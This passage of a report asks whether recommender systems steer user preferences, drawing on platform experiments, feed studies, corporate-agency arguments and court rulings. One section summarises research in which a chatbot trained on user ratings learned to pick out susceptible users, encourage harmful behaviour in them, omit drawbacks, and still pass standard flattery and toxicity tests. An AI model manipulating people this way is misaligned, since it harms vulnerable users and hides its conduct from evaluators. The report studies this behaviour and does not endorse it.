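| Facebook notifications | activity, minus a cost per notification | later activity, with no stated limit | significant gain |
| SlateQ on YouTube | engagement | a fixed number of days | significantly longer engagement per session |
| Kuaishou retention system | users returning | across visits | significantly higher retention |
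| Kuaishou user-author system | value of a user's tie to an author | the whole relationship | watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| RecoMind | engagement | one session | watch events +8.85%, saved videos +3.69% |
| Pinterest revisit model | predicted returns to saved Pins | up to seven days | clicks on revisited Pins +0.95% to +1.42% |
| Action-timing model | actions and their timing | the present video | retention +0.162% |

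The percentages aren't comparable, since a watch event is much easier to produce than a returning user. The retention gains are small but matter at this scale. However, the user-author paper surely overstates them when it equates a 0.02 percent gain with millions of additional active users, because 0.02 percent of a billion people is 200,000.

Newer *generative* recommenders produce items one after another, much as a language model produces words, and engineers often finish their training with reinforcement learning. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) says that in two of these systems, OxygenREC and Kuaishou's OneRec, this stage makes the generator agree with the platform's ranker and doesn't optimize long-term reward. If the ranker predicts only immediate responses, the generator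 will be just as myopic.

Matveev and colleagues' own music recommender is trained to value later responses as well as immediate ones. A like is worth 1 and listening to a whole track is worth 0.1, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so a like ten tracks later counts for about a third as much as one now. Training counts rewards only within a single run of recommended tracks, so it gives no credit for a change in taste that leads to more likes next week. The system uses the user's history, including tracks the user searched for. When choosing a track, it can also use a model of the user to simulate responses to several possible continuations, then pick the track with the highest predicted total reward. This is planning in a fairly literal sense. Matveev and colleagues tested it only on recorded data, where simulating more futures raised the predicted totals.

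### Steering or better matching?

These live tests show that users did more of what the platform rewarded the systems for, but not whether the systems changed people or gave them more of what they already wanted, because either would increase watching and return visits.

Better matching is a plausible explanation for higher retention, since later behavior is evidence of present taste. Someone who comes back to a saved Pin a week later probably valued it more than someone who clicked once and forgot it. For example, part of the action-timing model's gain came from raising the scores of videos that users like late in the viewing, when they have seen enough to judge. Retention rose even though the model's score contains no term for future visits, so a rise in retention is not by itself a sign of steering.

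Training can also credit the wrong post for later engagement. Suppose people at home in the evening click on documentaries and then watch whatever comes next for another hour, while people on a bus click on short clips and stop watching when they get off five minutes later. If the system can't tell the two situations apart, training will credit documentaries with an hour of engagement that they didn't cause. The system will then favor documentaries for their apparent long-term value, without having learned anything about how they affect people.

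SlateQ comes closest to separating the explanations, because the two groups' rankers had the same inputs and design and differed in whether the target counted later visits. Any systematic difference in their recommendations therefore came from the target. But session times can't show whether a video raised later engagement by giving someone a new interest, by introducing them to a channel they would always have liked, or just by leaving them in the mood for another video.

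Opening an app is a habit, and Kuaishou rewards its retention system for strengthening it. If the system picks certain videos because they bring people back, it steers that habit under this report's definition, even if nobody's tastes change. A restaurant that improves its menu to win regulars does something similar. Whether this is sinister depends on how the system gets people to return, which the retention figures don't show.

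A platform could add Freitas-Groff's proposed test to SlateQ's experiment and give both groups the same feed after some weeks. If the long-horizon group still chose differently from the other group, that would be evidence that optimizing for later engagement had changed those users, though it wouldn't show whether they had new tastes or new information.

Averages also don't show how an effect is spread across users. Kuaishou's 0.131 percent rise in watch time could mean that everyone watched a few seconds more, or that 1 percent of users watched 13 percent more and the rest watched the same amount. The second possibility matters if a system can find the people who are easiest to influence.

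### Chatbots that found the susceptible users

Language models can learn to do this, at least with simulated people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. Most rated good advice highly, but some gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

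Even when only 2 percent of users were of this second kind, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage harmful behavior in them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. When every user rewarded harmful encouragement, adding safety examples did little to prevent that encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data.

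These therapy conversations were a single turn long. The chatbot's reward came immediately and depended on a susceptibility the user already had, so the chatbot could earn it without changing anyone for later gain. This resembles reallyeli's by-product explanation more than Russell's, and it means that a myopic system can do serious harm to a small group. A feed with a long record of each user has similar information, but it can only choose among existing posts, not write a message to suit the person.

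Another setting was closer to steering. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, expecting more manipulation, but found no significant increase compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

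## What experiments on real users show about changed preferences

Live tests like SlateQ's measure viewing time and return visits, which can rise for several reasons. Suppose someone who used to watch one boxing video a week now watches ten. The table gives five possible explanations, of which only the last is a preference shift.

| What changed | Why the person watches more boxing | How to check |
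|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The feed now puts boxing at the top | Give them the same feed as everyone else |
| Belief | They have learned that a certain channel is good | Give everyone the same information |
| Habit | They open the app and start a fight video without thinking | Interrupt the routine, for example by moving a button |
| Impulse | The thumbnails are hard to resist, though they would rather not have watched | Ask them later, or let them choose in advance |
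| Preference | They care more about boxing than they used to | See whether a difference remains after the other checks |

No experiment described here includes all of these checks, so none cleanly isolates a changed preference, though several rule out one or two of the alternative explanations.

### Why watching isn't the same as wanting

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why even a platform that aims only to please its users can misread their behavior. Their example is someone who empties a bowl of potato chips at a party, who may want more or may wish the host would take the bowl away.

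In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. With probability p, a post appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next post without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each post there is a probability 1 − q that the reflective side has had enough and gets nothing more out of the session. The average session then lasts

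1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

posts. The first term counts the posts the user gets something out of, and the second counts the posts they scroll through after they have had enough.

Suppose q is 0.9, each worthwhile post is worth 2 units to the user, and the time spent on any post is worth 1 unit elsewhere. If p is 0.5, the average session lasts 11 posts and leaves the user 20 − 11 = 9 units better off. If the platform finds more gripping posts and p rises to 0.9, sessions grow to 19 posts but the benefit falls to 1 unit. At p = 0.95, the user would see 29 posts and lose 9 units, so the reflective side, which can foresee this loss, stops opening the app. A platform that tracks session length would see steady progress until the user quit.

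Suppose instead that the platform keeps p at 0.5 and raises the average number of worthwhile posts from 10 to 18. Sessions again last 19 posts, but the user gains 17 units instead of 1. We can't tell the two cases apart by session length, and the user's reflective side doesn't value any post more than before in either case.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. That is debatable, since people can judge their own pleasures too harshly. But even without this assumption, their model shows that rising engagement is poor evidence that preferences have changed.

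### Ratings, beliefs and movies

Asking people what they like avoids this problem, but a recommendation can change their answer. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested this in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), which reports three laboratory experiments with television shows and jokes. The researchers showed participants predicted ratings, some of which had been raised or lowered. Participants' own ratings moved in the same direction, and larger distortions caused larger shifts. The effect also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so they weren't just reacting to seeing a number.

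The experiments are good evidence that recommendations influence how much people say they like something, at least right away. It is less clear whether participants enjoyed the shows more or only reported a different rating, and the experiments can't show that a taste changed permanently. They do suggest that predicted ratings are performative, meaning that they can influence the ratings they are meant to predict.

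The best evidence on beliefs comes from MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends movies but doesn't show them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) followed more than 1,000 of its users for six months. For each user, they took the 750 movies the site rated highest and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend movies from the first group. For the second, the researchers only asked users how good they expected the movies to be, which drew attention to the movies without recommending them. The researchers left the third group alone as a control.

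Users watched about 1.2 percent of the control movies, 1.4 percent of the movies they were only asked about, and 3.0 percent of the movies in the recommendation group. So drawing attention to a movie had a small effect, and recommending it had a much larger one. When users had been unsure about a movie, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations toward the site's prediction. It also raised their chance of opening the movie's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a base of 1.2 percent.

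Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work largely by informing people. This supports Freitas-Groff's objection that a system can change what people choose without changing what they want. However, answering a survey question about a movie isn't quite the same as seeing it on a recommendation page, perhaps several times, so some of the gap between 1.4 and 3.0 percent could still come from exposure.

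The researchers also found signs that watching one movie teaches people about similar ones, so someone who enjoys a Korean thriller may watch several more even though their taste hasn't changed.

### What engagement ranking selects

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study that compared what Twitter's ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the first ten from a chronological feed of accounts they followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked about every tweet.

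In the ranked feed, 62 percent of political tweets expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. The ranked tweets also made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation, or SD, measures how much answers typically vary). Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 SD, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18 SD.

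Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for this sort of gap between what users engage with and what they want. The gap also fits reallyeli's by-product explanation. The users rated each tweet as they read it, so the study doesn't show whether any of these feelings lasted.

When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, mostly because the new order removed tweets from the other political side, including hostile ones. Hostility toward that side didn't fall, so people's stated preferences can be one-sided too. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 US users and described engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

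### Do feeds change political attitudes?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes included reducing reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, removing political ads, and restoring a chronological feed. None had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes, but the chronological feed changed how much political content people saw and led them to use the platforms less.

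*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that, in one of these experiments, people who saw fewer posts from like-minded sources engaged with fewer of them in total but were more likely to engage with each one they saw. They spent about as much time on Facebook as before. This is roughly what one would expect if their tastes hadn't changed and Facebook showed them less of what they liked.

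Turning an algorithm off for a few months doesn't undo its earlier effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that algorithmic recommendations may have shaped whom a person follows, and that these connections remain when the feed is temporarily changed. Even a chronological feed contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and then shared.

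An experiment on X in the summer of 2023 supports this criticism. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

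Turning the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, people became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on these views. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their *affective polarization*, which is hostility toward supporters of the other party.

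The reason may be which accounts people followed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Afterwards, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. X's algorithm could thus have a lasting effect on what people see by changing whom they follow, without changing their tastes.

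The opinions are harder to classify. Ranking immigration above health care might reflect a new preference, while a new view of the Trump investigations might reflect new information. Gauthier and colleagues also caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the study couldn't measure. And the experiment can't show why the algorithm promoted conservative posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm may have promoted conservative posts partly because it favors popular ones.

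Directly changing the mix of posts in a feed can affect hostility between parties. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. In one experiment they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed, and in the other they added more of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American polarization.

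The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but a survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Some of the change in attitude did last until that survey, though nobody knows how long it lasted after that.

Neither experiment significantly changed how much people used X or engaged with posts. If hostile people engage no more than others, a feed can't increase engagement by making people hostile. But the lack of a significant change is weak evidence, because the experiment that added hostile posts was too small to detect effects that would matter to a platform. Its 529 participants viewed roughly 585,000 posts during the week of treatment, whereas detecting a rise in clicks from 1 to 1.01 percent in the earlier example took about 8 million views per group.

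Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, such as promoting posts that appeal to both parties or adding news from reliable outlets. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, but time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day.

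These results don't support a simple version of Russell's claim that small nudges add up. Months of altered feeds changed feelings by about as much as one week did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the interventions differed and Stray and colleagues couldn't alter the feeds on people's phones. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from those who stayed.

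Experiments with YouTube recommendations have changed what people watch more easily than what they think. Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of the site and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025). In three of them, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some people saw four recommendations with a balance of views, while others saw three that agreed with the last video and one that didn't. The fourth assigned people to video sequences that either grew more extreme or stayed the same.

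In experiments by Liu and colleagues, slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they watched, but barely affected their political attitudes. The sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure or on a small group of susceptible people.

### When the recommender changes and the user doesn't

The user and the recommender usually learn at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, changed only the recommender. In their month-long experiment with 2,142 frequent YouTube users, a browser extension played news videos in a background tab for one group for two weeks. People in this group didn't see the videos, but YouTube added the videos to their viewing histories.

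YouTube then recommended more news to these people, and they watched more of it. The increase persisted after the background videos stopped. The researchers showed another group a banner about the benefits of following the news, but the banner had no detectable effect. Watching more news didn't change people's political attitudes or the accuracy of their beliefs.

The people hadn't seen the background videos, so those videos couldn't have given them a taste for news. The extra viewing came from what YouTube recommended. So a system's record of a user can keep changing the user's behavior even when the record is wrong.

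### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos of less than 30 seconds, gently reminding viewers that it was late. From April 29 to May 6, the platform boosted these videos' scores by a small constant between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of its users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. The platform shows a typical user about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed very little of anyone's feed.

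Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the boosted group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more overall.

These averages include many people who never saw a reminder. Only 18.5 percent of the boosted group saw one, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. For people who saw a reminder because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate that total use rose by 13.5 percent and late-night use by 93 percent. For someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours a day on the app, a 13.5 percent rise is about 15 minutes more a day.

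After the campaign ended, total use remained 0.8 to 1.0 percent higher for six weeks before the difference disappeared, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher after eight weeks. Users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as one would expect if the boost worked as intended. Time spent on live streams, which a separate part of the app supplies, also showed no effect.

Luo and colleagues explain this as accidental exploration. Before the campaign, the system showed some people few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they would like more. The boost exposed them to a celebrity, and the system learned from their reactions that they liked this sort of entertainment. It kept showing them related videos after the boost ended.

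The feeds changed in a way that fits this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games rose from 3.92 percent to about 4.07 percent, while the share about books fell. Categories generally gained more if they had often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds before the campaign.

Another possible explanation is that the reminders advertised celebrity entertainment and made people want more of it. Luo and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of recommended videos that people watched. This share rose in almost every category, but not significantly more in celebrity-related ones than in others. They take this as evidence that the system had become better at matching videos to people, though they can't rule out that the campaign made people keener on the platform in general.

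Another reason for caution is that Luo and colleagues inferred from changes in the feeds that the system had updated, and didn't observe the update itself. Also, the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.58 percent of its previous level after the campaign, compared with 3.89 percent for games, which is a little odd if the system mainly learned that people liked celebrities.

The platform's score also uses the time of day. If the campaign got some people used to staying up late, and late-night viewers tend to watch games and anime, their feeds would shift toward those categories even if the system had learned nothing new about celebrities. Comparing both groups' feeds at the same hour would help test this.

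Luo and colleagues also predicted that the system would learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison with the control group may understate the overall effect, because the platform trains its system partly on data from all users.

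If Luo and colleagues' explanation is right, the system adapted to people rather than steering them. Employees decided to show the reminders, which the ranking system would usually have placed too low for people to see, and the system then adjusted to how people responded. The explanation depends on people already liking the additional content, so their preferences needn't have changed. If the campaign instead gave people a late-night habit, it did change their preferences, but the system hadn't chosen the reminders for that effect.

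The platform tried to reduce late-night use and got weeks of extra use instead. A system that just keeps learning what people respond to could have produced this result, although it looks purposeful from outside. The platform's score combines predicted reactions to each video, and the experiment didn't test whether training also counted anything that happened later.

### What it would take to detect steering

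All of these experiments changed what people saw or what a system recorded about them, then measured the effects. To detect steering, researchers would have to change what a system is rewarded for in training and see whether its recommendations change. Of the live tests, SlateQ's came closest to doing this.

Experiments with browser extensions can estimate whether a type of post changes real users and whether the changed users engage more. This would show whether a recommender system has an incentive to change its users. The experiments can't show whether training has made the system act on that incentive, because they don't change the platform's own ranker.

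Long experiments by the companies could reveal effects that build up over time. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a Netflix experiment in which a control group stayed on an older recommender while other users received every personalization improvement released during the experiment. But this comparison combines many changes, so a difference in what people watch could come from better matching, more information or steering.

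A better test would repeat SlateQ's comparison over several months and end with the common feed that Freitas-Groff proposes. Researchers would also find the posts that only the long-horizon ranker favors and show them to a random subset of users, to test whether the posts cause later engagement. If they do, that would be strong evidence of steering. Surveys before, during and after the experiment would help show whether the ranker had changed users' preferences or something else about them.

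An outside researcher would need data that platforms rarely release:

- the posts the system considered for each user, with their scores, including those it didn't show;
- the probability that it would show each post, so that researchers can make use of its random exploration;
- the version of the model that each user had, and what its training rewarded;
- each user's behavior over months, in enough detail to find small groups who respond strongly.

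Records of users' behavior alone aren't enough to show how recommendations affect preferences. Research on Amazon ratings has tried to measure a "barrier to exit", meaning how much a user must do before the recommendations reflect a change of taste. This can be measured only for people whose tastes did change and who left enough ratings to show it. The sample therefore leaves out the people who matter most, those whom the recommendations kept from changing.

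Platforms' records also don't include what people believed before they chose. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) shows one way to collect these beliefs, by asking people about movies they haven't yet seen. Doing the same for a feed would be harder because people see hundreds of short posts a day and form no opinion of most of them beforehand.

Without a platform's help, researchers can test a feed only by using it. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X, each controlled by a language model with a fixed persona. The algorithmic feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. Because the personas couldn't change, the study separated what the feed supplied from changes in the users.

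Researchers could adapt this method to reallyeli's test by creating some accounts that become more active after seeing polarizing posts and others that don't. But X trains its model on so many real users that a thousand artificial accounts would hardly affect what it learns. Researchers could see how the current policy responds to a particular history, but not whether training favored that response because it changes people.

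## The case that the company is the optimizer

X's employees decide what its recommender is trained to favor. From this, skeptics about algorithmic agency argue that if anything sets out to change users, it is the company.

Employees choose which actions count as engagement and how much each is worth. They track revenue and how many people return next month, figures that a myopic ranking model never receives. They run experiments and keep the changes that raise their metrics. They can also abandon a metric because of a newspaper story, a lawsuit or an argument in a meeting. The ranking model does none of this. If it predicts likes, it will keep predicting them just as accurately even if the posts people like make them leave the platform.

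Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are good evidence for this view. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid quotes a presentation from May 2020 in which employees described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens". In one graphic, arrows ran from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". The arrows trace a path from the company's decision, through the user's habits, to a number the company cares about, much as a causal influence diagram does. A ranker that predicts one response to one post has no comparable path. The graphic shows that employees had a theory of how to affect what users do later, though it doesn't prove that anyone at Meta sent more notifications because of it.

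### What makes a company an agent

Philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that organizations, as well as people, can have goals. On this view, "Meta wants more engagement" is not just shorthand for what its managers want. Building on earlier work with Philip Pettit, List defines an intentional agent as an entity with states that represent how things are, other states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on its goals in light of its beliefs. A platform company seems to qualify. Its research reports represent what users do, its targets for revenue and retention are its goals, and it acts by changing the recommender's weights or the app.

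List argues that this is more than a metaphor. His premises are that we can't make sense of what some organizations do without treating them as agents, and that if we need to ascribe a property to something to explain its behavior, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property. Economists model firms as rational agents that maximize profit, and List suggests that such a firm may fit the model better than any human does. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify as an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. A company with internal disagreements can still qualify, as long as we need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does overall.

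A company can adopt a conclusion that most of its managers reject. Suppose three managers are considering a change to a feed, and the company's rule is to launch any change that will raise retention and won't harm users.

| | Will it raise retention? | Is it harmless? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | yes | yes | yes |
| Second manager | yes | no | no |
| Third manager | no | yes | no |
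| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the managers vote on whether to launch the change, they reject it by two to one. But if they vote on the first two questions and then apply the rule, the company launches it. List and Pettit draw on formal results showing that, in general, a group that wants its views to be rational as a whole can't always take its view on each question from its members' views on that question. List adds that in extreme cases a group can hold an attitude that none of its members share. So even if no employee wanted some effect on users, the company could still have been aiming at it.

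List thinks sophisticated AI systems can meet the same conditions for agency as people and organizations, though some weaker ones may be best viewed as "advanced tools". A ranking model that only predicts responses seems to be one of these tools. But List also describes group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, and he expects the boundaries between the two to blur. A platform could then be a single agent made partly of people and partly of software, with the ranking model as the part that predicts responses.

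### The commercial motive

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is the best-known account of why a company would want to change its users. Zuboff argues that technology companies profit from predicting what people will do, and that the most reliable predictions come from intervening to shape their behavior. This is similar to Russell's claim about predictability, except that Zuboff attributes the motive to companies.

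Cooper and Arnao, of Georgetown University, put more weight on advertising and weak competition. Most social media users pay nothing, so a platform can earn more from them by selling more of their attention to advertisers. Many users who would prefer a different design stay because everyone else is on the platform. Companies therefore have a reason to keep testing designs that hold attention, even if users feel worse afterwards.

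TikTok is a difficult case for the argument about competition. It broke into the market with a feed built around engagement, and YouTube and Instagram responded with similar products, so a serious new rival led to more feeds of the same kind. Cooper and Arnao point out that the rivals all depend on advertising and have the same incentives. That is probably right, but it attributes some of the optimizing to the market rather than the company. If a platform that puts its users' long-term interests first loses those users to one that doesn't, no single company has much choice about what to optimize.

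### YouTube changes its target

In 2012, people at YouTube changed the ranking model's target from clicks to watch time, which the model couldn't have done itself. Arvind Narayanan explains in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that YouTube then ranked videos by how long it expected a user to watch them. A video that the user didn't click on counted as zero minutes, and a click followed by a quick exit counted for very little.

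Suppose 10 percent of viewers click on a misleading video and leave after half a minute on average, while 4 percent click on an honest one and watch for six minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video first, but ranking by expected watch time puts the honest one first, with 0.24 minutes per viewer against 0.05. More training on clicks would not have changed the order, because even a model that predicted every click perfectly would have kept the misleading video on top. Someone at YouTube had to decide that clicks were the wrong thing to predict.

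People also choose what the model learns from. In 2016, YouTube researchers wrote that they trained on whether users finished videos rather than on thumbs-up ratings or surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more data on viewing. Narayanan objects that such data mostly records automatic, emotional reactions. If so, the engineers' choice to use the more plentiful data also made the feed respond more to those reactions.

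### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

When Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" score in 2018, it said it wanted to show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from media companies and brands. Narayanan pieced together how the score worked from Facebook's descriptions and documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. Like X's score, it was a weighted sum of predicted interactions. Facebook then adjusted the sum according to how close the user was to the person who posted.

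In principle, that adjustment was unnecessary, because the model could learn for itself whose posts a user engages with. Narayanan reads it as an attempt by people at Facebook to override the logic of engagement. They were willing to give up some engagement now for long-term satisfaction, which the algorithm couldn't measure.

Facebook also gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, presumably to find posts that might go viral and boost them further. In 2019 it realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Posts that provoked outrage and division were gaining reach. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the weight for comments high.

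The holiday photo and the provocative question from the first scoring example show why the cut might not have been enough. In that example, a like had a weight of 1 and a comment had an invented weight of 15, so the photo scored 0.13 and the question scored 0.19. Suppose the photo also has a 0.001 chance of a reshare and the question has a 0.004 chance.

| Weight of a reshare | Holiday photo | Provocative question |
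|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The cut removes more than half of the question's lead, but the question still ranks first because it attracts comments. Narayanan suspects that the 2020 change backfired too, since posts that invite comments would have done even better under the new weights, and divisive posts reliably attract comments. A former social media producer for Fox News described deliberately posting divisive content to get comments. Narayanan concedes that nobody outside the company can confirm the suspicion without more internal documents.

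In early 2021, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to tell them apart. Posts that reached more people were more likely to be "bad for the world." The first successful model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

This decision supports the company view better than anything else in the Facebook case. Employees had evidence of what users thought was bad, a model that reduced it, and a metric that fell when they used the model. They chose to give up some of the improvement to protect the metric. An outsider who assumed that Facebook wanted frequent visits could have predicted this without knowing who was in the meeting. List has this sort of explanation in mind. But the decision isn't evidence of steering, because people may have opened the app less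 simply because the suppressed posts had been entertaining, whether or not those posts had changed anyone.

### Did Facebook choose the result?

The 2018 change is harder to explain on the company view. Facebook said it wanted more contact between friends and family, but by Narayanan's account it got the opposite. He thinks engineers have "very little" control over the effects of recommendation algorithms. At Facebook they could adjust a few weights, while a trained model supplied the probabilities for every user and post.

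However, Narayanan traces much of this lack of control to two principles the engineers held: neutrality toward posts that didn't break or nearly break the rules, and the belief that the algorithm knows best. On this view, the model will detect what users want more of, so employees don't have to decide which posts should do well. But leaving that decision to a model that optimizes engagement is itself the company's choice. Facebook can therefore be the only agent involved even though it failed to foresee the result.

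In February 2026, Narayanan testified as an expert witness in the New Mexico case. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, he said that Meta could optimize for educational goals, give more weight to safety, or ask users more often what they truly value. This is consistent with the essay, because a platform can be free to choose its goals and still be bad at predicting what will happen when its software optimizes for them.

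According to the same judgment, Meta found in internal tests in June 2019 that Instagram users who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar accounts. Teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children to abuse them. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at the company, attributed this to a product that is very good at connecting people with their interests, whatever those are. Surely nobody at Meta intended this. But after those tests some people there knew about it and could look for a way to stop it, whereas the recommender had only learned which accounts go together.

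Companies can be responsible for harms they didn't aim at. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level, yet no one bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. Theorists of group agency often argue that the company itself should be held responsible in such cases. List would also hold individuals responsible for a system's actions to the extent that they designed it, authorized it or knowingly operated it. He doubts that the system's unpredictability alone excuses them.

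By these standards, Facebook and the people who set its weights bear some responsibility for the effects of those weights. But a company can be responsible for an outcome without optimizing for it, as the ferry company was for the sinking.

### Whose choice is a feed in court?

US courts have mostly treated a feed's choices as the platform's own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms make expressive choices when they apply their own content standards to a feed, but it left open the case of feeds that respond solely to what users do. Later that year, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court heard a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm promoted a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. According to a summary by the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, the appeals court found that the algorithm was TikTok's own "expressive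 activity", so Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what other people post, didn't bar certain claims.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). Meta has appealed (AP, 2026). In August, Judge Biedscheid found that Meta "knowingly designed" its platforms to maximize engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. He ordered it to pay $567 million to abate the harm, on top of $375 million in penalties from an earlier jury trial. Meta said it would appeal this ruling too (PBS, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, ending a federal trial before the jury reached a verdict (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta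 reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

These findings support the claim that companies choose what their feeds maximize. They provide much less evidence about steering, since a company can be negligent without intending harm and can knowingly maximize engagement without knowing how its software does so.

### How experiments can select steering

A company can also steer its users without anyone there realizing it. Suppose engineers test new weights that make a feed slightly more argumentative. The new weights reduce clicks by 0.04 per visit, but each visit also makes the user a little more combative, which adds 0.0006 clicks to every later visit. At three visits a day, the new weights lose a total of about 0.7 clicks per user in a one-week test but gain about 2.5 in a 60-day test. Engineers who run the longer test will probably adopt the new weights, even if they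 don't know that the gain comes from making users more combative.

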